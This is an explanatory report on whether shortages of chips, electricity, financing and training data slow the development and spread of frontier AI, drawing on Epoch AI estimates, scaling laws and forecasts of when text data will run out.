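# Do limits on compute, data and deployment slow the growth and spread of AI capability?

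## What would it mean for AI progress to be limited?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) products run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Building a frontier model takes computer chips, electricity to run them, data for the model to learn from, researchers and money. For years, developers have improved their models by using more of these inputs and by finding better methods.

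Some researchers expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, and progress to become extremely fast once it does. A common reply is that the supply of chips, power, data and money cannot grow as fast as software can improve, so shortages will slow progress. Testing that reply requires distinguishing the parts of AI progress, because a shortage can slow one part without affecting another.

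### Three dates for one capability

A new AI capability first exists inside a company, then becomes available for ordinary users to buy, and later comes into wide use. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology's use among people and firms, as distinct from its invention or release.

An AI capability can exist long before it is released, and be released long before many people use it. OpenAI had a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, by November 2023 at the latest. This system was known as Q*, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety research group Redwood Research. Nearly a year after that release, hardly anyone was using reasoning models. In August 2025, the developer Simon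 Willison quoted figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had just risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of paying "Plus" users from 7% to 24% (Willison, 2025). Most people had never used the old menu for choosing a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), connect the jump to GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released with a switcher that picks the model for the user.

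A case from 2026 shows two limits affecting the middle date. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to its system card, the document that reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic then offered the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards. Customers who paid by usage had full access at once. Subscribers on flat monthly plans got two weeks of access, after which they would have to buy credits until the company had enough computing capacity to put the model back into their plans. Worry about misuse therefore held up the general release, and a shortage of capacity held up the cheapest way of getting the model, but neither changed when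 Anthropic itself had it.

Other limits affect different dates. If a company has too few chips to train its next model, the first date slips and delays the other two. If it has the chips but hospitals, banks and law firms take years to change how they work, only the third date slips. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread much as electricity did, describe four stages: the model, the product built on it, the user's learning, and the changes in organisations and law that must follow. They expect the effects on society to be gradual even if capability keeps advancing rapidly. Their argument for slow change is therefore mostly about the third date, and we can infer little about what exists inside the laboratories from figures showing that few firms use AI. By contrast, the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between public and internal models makes capability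 more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it and react.

The dates partly depend on each other, though. Customers' payments help buy the next round of chips, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even minor friction in releasing models would slow revenue and then growth in computing power. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention, as it did with self-driving cars. But holding back a product can also free chips for research, so a company that does this may reach its next model sooner, at least while investors keep funding it.

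### What the chips do

"Compute" means computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute is used to produce a model that the company then releases or uses. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Experimental compute is used for research runs that test ideas but do not themselves produce the released model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, compute policy specialist Lennart Heim gave the rule of thumb that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, inference needs close to a hundred times the compute.

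AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. People often overlook this work when they divide the compute budget between training and serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the company never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs took about 12% and 23% of the spending. Final runs probably made up a somewhat higher share of the actual computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time. Serving customers also takes a large share of compute budgets. Epoch AI, a research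 group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

All three uses compete because much of the hardware can do any of them. While a chip is serving customers, it isn't available for experiments. Anthropic schedules training around peak customer demand to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When capacity runs short, a company has to cut something, and during the 2026 shortage some of the cuts affected users.

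These uses of compute are also becoming harder to separate. A company can get a better answer by training a better model or by letting an existing model work longer on the question, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives this as a reason to expect similar spending on the two. Researchers also now have models write much of their code, which is another use of inference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A company's total compute therefore doesn't show how much of it is used to advance the frontier.

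### Data, tokens and algorithmic progress

Training data is the material a model learns from. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Developers measure text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, and charge for model use by the token. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so $50 bought about 750,000 words of output.

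Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It comes from better model designs and training methods, and from better-chosen data. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 900 chips this year would take 300 next year and 100 the year after. They list other estimates of up to tenfold. They also note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Algorithmic progress is the only input that can, in principle, grow without a factory, and the case for very fast progress depends on it.

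### Rapid takeoff and scarce inputs

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last months or a few years.

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Finding better algorithms is intellectual work. Once AI does that work as well as the best researchers, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night, and share any discovery with all of them at once. Each discovery then allows the same chips to run better AI researchers, or more of them, which make the next discovery sooner. If every round is shorter than the last, progress keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside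 inputs, a condition called self-sustaining acceleration. Automating research is not enough to guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Economists have built formal models of these competing effects.

But AI progress also depends on physical resources. Developers need chips to test ideas about training, more chips and data to train the resulting model at full scale, and more chips again to serve it to users. Heim points out that software companies could once grow ten or a hundred times over at short notice, whereas a chipmaker that builds a factory and cannot fill it goes bankrupt, and gas turbine makers have seen a decade of flat demand. Money is also a limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's stock of AI chips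 tripled. A leading company can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a few years by taking a larger share of it. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year from a level of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more generally that AI cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside it.

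The two positions differ on how far better thinking can replace additional chips. Neither requires the claim that progress would stop. Epoch AI itself expects no "wall" if compute growth slows, since constant spending still adds chips every year and researchers can train new models even on a fixed stock.

### A bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is an input so hard to replace that more of the other inputs adds little until it grows too. Take a research project that lasts ten hours. Nine of them go on tasks that AI can speed up, such as writing code and reading results, and one goes on waiting for an experiment to run. Now make the nine hours' work 100 times faster. It takes 5.4 minutes. The experiment still takes an hour, so the project takes 65.4 minutes, and the whole has become about nine times faster:

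speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Making the nine hours of fast tasks even faster adds little to the total speed-up. With those tasks at 1,000 times their old speed, the project goes 9.9 times faster, up from 9.2 at 100 times, and if they took no time at all it would go 10 times faster. Halving the length of the experiment, with the other tasks still at 100 times their old speed, raises the total speed-up to about 17.

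Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to algorithms. If training consists of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency rises for a while and then levels off at a limit set by the other.

The example may not carry over to real research, because it assumes that nothing can replace the slow hour. In economists' terms, it sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at zero. Real researchers can substitute to some extent, by thinking harder about which experiment to run or by running a smaller one. How far they can do this is an open question, and Cunningham and colleagues read the best-known attempt to measure it in AI research as inconclusive. Even with the bottleneck, research in the example becomes nine times faster, so ten years' worth would take about thirteen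 months. An argument against rapid takeoff therefore has to show that a bottleneck limits progress early, as well as that it exists.

### Slower growth and later arrival

Some limits reduce the rate of growth, while others only cause a one-time delay. Suppose some measure of AI quadruples every year. If safety tests or a late data centre hold it up for six months, it reaches every later level six months late, and the delay never grows. If a shortage instead cuts growth from fourfold to twofold a year, the measure takes six years rather than three to reach 64 times its starting level, and twelve years rather than six to reach 4,096 times. The delay then grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

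Gains divide in the same way. If a program uses half of what a chip can theoretically do, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect improvements of this sort to produce "growth spurts" that fade. The ten-hour project is also a spurt, but in the speed of research, which rises ninefold and then stays there. Discoveries would come much faster than before, but self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising.

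A fixed delay can also matter more as progress speeds up. Buck and Anders make this point about outsiders who learn of new models a couple of months late, since far more would happen in those two months if progress were very fast. If capability, on whatever measure, grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay in release leaves the public model behind the company's internal one by a factor of 1.4. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same delay leaves the public model behind by a factor of more than three.

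## How fast is AI computing power growing, and what holds it back?

A shortage of chips or electricity slows AI's growth, rather than delaying it once, only if supply grows more slowly than developers want year after year. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether that would happen before 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (twofold) or solar capacity (1.5-fold) had grown at their peaks.

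### What looked possible in 2024

The study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* covered electric power, chips, training data, and the delays in passing signals around a large computer. For each, Epoch AI conservatively estimated what would be available in 2030 and calculated the largest training run it would allow. It assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the power or chips for a single run, and that a run could last two to nine months. Epoch AI gave its results in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train.

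Epoch AI's power estimate, for example, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continues, a run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then, less precise arithmetic to double that figure, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts, whereas even an aluminium smelter rarely needs much more than one.

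One company might be able to get 6 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030, but with little to spare. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. A company that had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run would have 8 gigawatts, spread over many sites, though the estimate has a wide range.

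| Limit in 2030 | Estimated supply | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Signal delays | not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Signal delays matter because training is partly sequential. A model processes a batch of text and is adjusted before it starts on the next batch. Within each batch, every layer of the model has to wait for the layer before it. Developers can use bigger batches to reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch improves the model less and less. Training a model of a given size therefore takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips a company owns. Epoch AI called this the "latency wall" and found that growing training runs would reach the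 other limits well before this one.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to run short first and chips next. It mostly left aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion. If the trends of 2025 continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, and the chips and buildings to train one would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI expected the compute used in frontier training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year, but the world's installed AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold. Both trends could continue for a while because a single frontier run used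 only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But at those rates a run's share would roughly double every year, and one run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years, so the trend could last until 2030 but not much longer.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Published estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing differ mainly because they measure different things. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

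An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year covers all available chips, not only new ones, and its period begins in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. Growth in the total should gradually slow towards the growth rate of new sales. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and slightly under 2.6-fold in 2027. This is consistent with a November 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which shows that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

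The largest single data centre has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements that its computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading machines had doubled every nine months before that. The newer estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI simulated errors in the data, the result ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Much larger sites should then open in Iowa and Louisiana, the largest with 3.7 million. If they open on time, the record will have grown about threefold a year from 2024 to the start of 2028.

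The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the gap between this and the faster growth in computing power should come from newer chips, which do more work per watt.

Company spending has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so OpenAI's threefold growth in spending would mean roughly fourfold growth in computing power, and Anthropic's fourfold would mean roughly fivefold. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, so the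 true figures for that year are probably lower.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| World stock of AI chips (2025 only) | 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |
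| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |

### Taking a larger share

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of room to increase their share. Together with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, they used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, openly available models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

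AI developers also use chips they don't own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so they can increase their share of the world's supply without waiting for new chips to be made. In 2026 Anthropic greatly increased its compute, without adding to the world's total, by agreeing to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

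How long the leading companies can keep gaining share of the world's compute depends on how fast the total grows. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as in the more recent figures, they reach 80% in a little over three years, in early 2029.

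### From silicon to a working data centre

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced dies, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's supply. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used much of the rest, so the AI companies could get more dies by outbidding other buyers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects this to get harder over the next few years, as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process and take up a larger share of its output.

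About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. This step, called advanced packaging, limited chip supply more than any other from late 2024 to early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded its capacity, which industry estimates put at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.

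Memory then became the bottleneck. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and chipmakers need it before packaging can begin. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% to 63% in two years, according to Epoch AI. The four big designers can get more logic dies by outbidding other buyers, but they already buy more than 90% of the memory supply, so they have to wait for new factories to get much more.

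A chip that takes four months to make can therefore stay scarce for years. The 16-week and eight-week figures are for production lines that already exist.

The chips also need data centres, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI (2025) gave two years or less for one-gigawatt sites. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front by Epoch AI's estimate, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. Installing chips in a finished building took CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

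A connection to the electricity grid is harder to speed up. It depends on the local utility and the region's spare capacity, so a plot with a finished connection is worth far more to a developer than bare land. Some companies buy electricity directly from a power station next door. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. Building new power stations takes even longer. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed three to five years to build large amounts of gas or solar power after the decision to do so, and the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years.

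Decisions already made therefore largely determine how much compute the world will have over the next two years. If an AI breakthrough suddenly made chips far more valuable, AI companies could outbid phone makers for silicon or rent chips from one another within months, but extra memory factories, buildings and power stations would take years to build.

### How much electricity will there be?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that use surged that year even as bottlenecks tightened. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three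 quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency said growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. It also found that projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

That projection is hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. Three quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio, the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then operating worldwide needed about 18 gigawatts. AI's electricity use would therefore grow by only 30% to 40% a year until 2030, depending on how fully operators used their capacity in 2025. Epoch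 AI found in 2024 that chips had been doing about 28% more work per watt each year. At these rates, computing power could grow about 1.7-fold a year, or twofold if efficiency improves as quickly as it seems to have at the largest sites.

This calculation is rough, and the IEA's scenario describes where current policies lead, not the most that anyone could build. Companies might supply more of their own power than the agency expects. But if the projection is about right, chip sales can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030.

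### Money

The constraint on the growth of compute keeps changing, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In 2025, data centre capacity held back growth. By early 2026, data centres were easier to get and chip production had become the limit. By the middle of 2026, financing was becoming one of the biggest obstacles.

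The evidence partly supports this. CoreWeave's installation time fell during 2025, which fits with data centre space becoming easier to find. But packaging was already short in late 2024, and memory became short in 2025 and has been scarce ever since, so chips were scarce during the year when SemiAnalysis says data centres were the main constraint. The shortages seem to overlap more than they alternate, and which one limits a buyer most depends on the buyer.

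That is especially true of money. Nishball and colleagues focus mainly on neoclouds, smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out. Lenders usually want a five-year contract under which a hyperscaler must pay whether or not it uses the chips. But hyperscalers can't guarantee trillions of dollars of other companies' debt, and many start-ups want chips for a year or less. Nvidia has begun to fill the gap by guaranteeing a minimum rent. In one of the article's examples, a neocloud rents out a chip for $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia guarantees $3.68 and takes 40% of the difference. SemiAnalysis expects AI debt to pass $7 trillion by 2029. It sells data and advice to the lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

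The largest AI developers have found it much easier to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which profits from selling those chips, would cover much of the loss on $30 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier companies. Their revenue was also rising quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to an annual rate of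 more than $40 billion.

By November, funding looked less secure. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion, according to press reports collected in Ma (2026), *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*. The credit rating agency S&P Global had lowered its outlook for Meta, and a large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Even Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, whose guarantee had made much of Anthropic's borrowing cheap, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. Yet SpaceX had just closed $40 billion of debt financing, and Microsoft had raised $25 billion. Analysts at Bank of America thought money was still plentiful for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects guaranteed by a supplier.

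There is good evidence that financing became tighter in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it has overtaken memory and power as the main limit on the frontier. Tight credit affects weak borrowers first. If neoclouds and start-ups can't borrow, the world's total compute will grow more slowly, but the strongest companies may find it easier to rent a larger share of it. OpenAI's difficulties suggest that a frontier company isn't necessarily a strong borrower.

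### Will supply keep up until 2030?

Supply has a good record so far. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled in the year after it became the bottleneck. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Spending has also been close to forecasts. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they invested $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The companies behind Anthropic's chip loan say it is the start of a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, over ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

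Growth in computing power could slow even if none of this fails. Hyperscalers' investment has been growing about 70% a year, which, along with better chips, has supported the 2.5-fold rise in computing power sold. Epoch AI expected all AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Nishball and colleagues forecast well over $2 trillion for 2028. Going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion in two years means growth of about 41% a year. With chips providing 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the amount of computing power added would grow about 1.8-fold a year, or about twofold if investment reached $2.5 trillion in 2028.

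Even a forecast in which the boom continues therefore implies slower growth in compute, close to the range possible under the IEA's electricity projection. Paying for 2.5-fold growth would probably take much higher revenue than most forecasters expect. According to Ma, the market research firm Gartner estimates that data centres must earn their owners a total of $8.5 trillion by 2030 for the spending to pay off, but that AI will bring in no more than $3.6 trillion. AI revenue has grown unusually fast so far, so the $3.6 trillion estimate could be far too low.

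A gradual slowdown starting around 2027 or 2028 looks more likely than either four more years of growth at the current rate or a sudden stop. Over four years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies yearly chip sales by about 39, compared with about 10 for 1.8-fold growth. The slowdown would affect the leading companies later than everyone else, because for the next two or three years they can still grow by taking chips that others would have used.

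## Is training data running out?

More chips help a developer only if there is useful data for them to process. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which developers feed it a vast amount of text and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. The world's stock of human writing grows slowly, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If bigger runs need more text, developers could run short of text before they run short of chips.

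### How much text a model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more of it. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The results fitted a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

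L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter, about 20, therefore hardly changes with scale.

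Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total compute is C = 6ND. If D is 20 times N, then:

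D = √(20C/6)

Under this rule, a training run with GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP needs about 8 trillion tokens. The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion, or 100 times as much text for 10,000 times the compute. Before Chinchilla, developers followed advice to use only 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. By that advice, that same increase in compute would have required only about 10 times as much text.

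The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but many developers use far more text than it recommends because a small model trained for longer costs less to run once customers use it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data are of higher quality.

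### When forecasters expected text to run out

Researchers at Epoch AI have twice forecast when developers will run out of text to train on. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better parts of the web, before 2026. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, because they thought developers would probably find ways to use data more efficiently.

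Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) pushed the date further into the future. It estimated that the 250 billion or so web pages in Google's index held about 510 trillion tokens. Developers would want to train on only 10% to 40% of those, but could use that portion several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

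| Forecast made in | Type of data | When developers would have used it all |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | Before 2026 |
| 2022 | Low-quality text | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2022 | Images | 2030 to 2060 |
| 2024 | Usable public text | 2026 to 2032, most likely 2028 |
| 2024 | The same, if models train on five times the best number of tokens per parameter | 2027 |

Both forecasts depend more on the demand for text than on its supply. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expected the text on the web to grow by no more than 10% a year. The number of internet users rises only 2% to 4% a year, and the average user doesn't seem to be writing much more. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

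Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on scaling used a similar estimate of how much text the web held. The largest known training set then had about 15 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of that amount. Training on all of it would allow 30 times the data and 30 times the parameters, and so about 900 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, Epoch AI expected text to become a limit in about five years.

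### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was wrong, mainly because it underestimated the supply. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The discovery that models can learn from the same text several times raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

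It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but demand for data seems to have grown more slowly than it assumed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger version of the model. That is about a tenth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026. The actual increase works out at about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock around 2032, or in late 2028 if growth returned to 2.4-fold.

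This comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, which could be much larger than the published ones. Published sets also contain model-generated text, which isn't part of the stock of human-written text.

The growth slowed partly because pre-training runs stopped growing as fast. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. OpenAI stopped following the trend after GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. A shortage of good text may have contributed to this disappointment. But developers had also found other ways to improve models, and these use much less human writing.

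### Getting more from human data

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training models on the same total number of tokens while varying how much of the text was new. Repeating the data a few times made almost no difference to the loss. After that, each further pass helped less, and some models trained for as many as 44 epochs began to get worse partway through. The team estimated that repetition can make a training set act as if it were at most three to 15 times larger. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for no more than a fivefold gain, because developers rarely use enough passes to get the rest. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so repetition can't delay the date in their 2024 forecast by much.

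Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that images and video might together triple the available data. It counted about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video online, and treated each image or second as worth about 22 tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, three times the data supports nine times the compute, which is only about 19 months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. That helps explain why Villalobos and colleagues thought images and video wouldn't prevent a shortage.

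The value of images for teaching language is also uncertain. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found that training on text and images together improved performance on both. The developers got good results by mixing in a fairly small share of images from early in training. These results don't show that a developer who has run out of text could train on video instead.

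Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding these tokens would delay a shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubted that developers could use most of them. The data belong to competing companies, and training on them would violate users' privacy.

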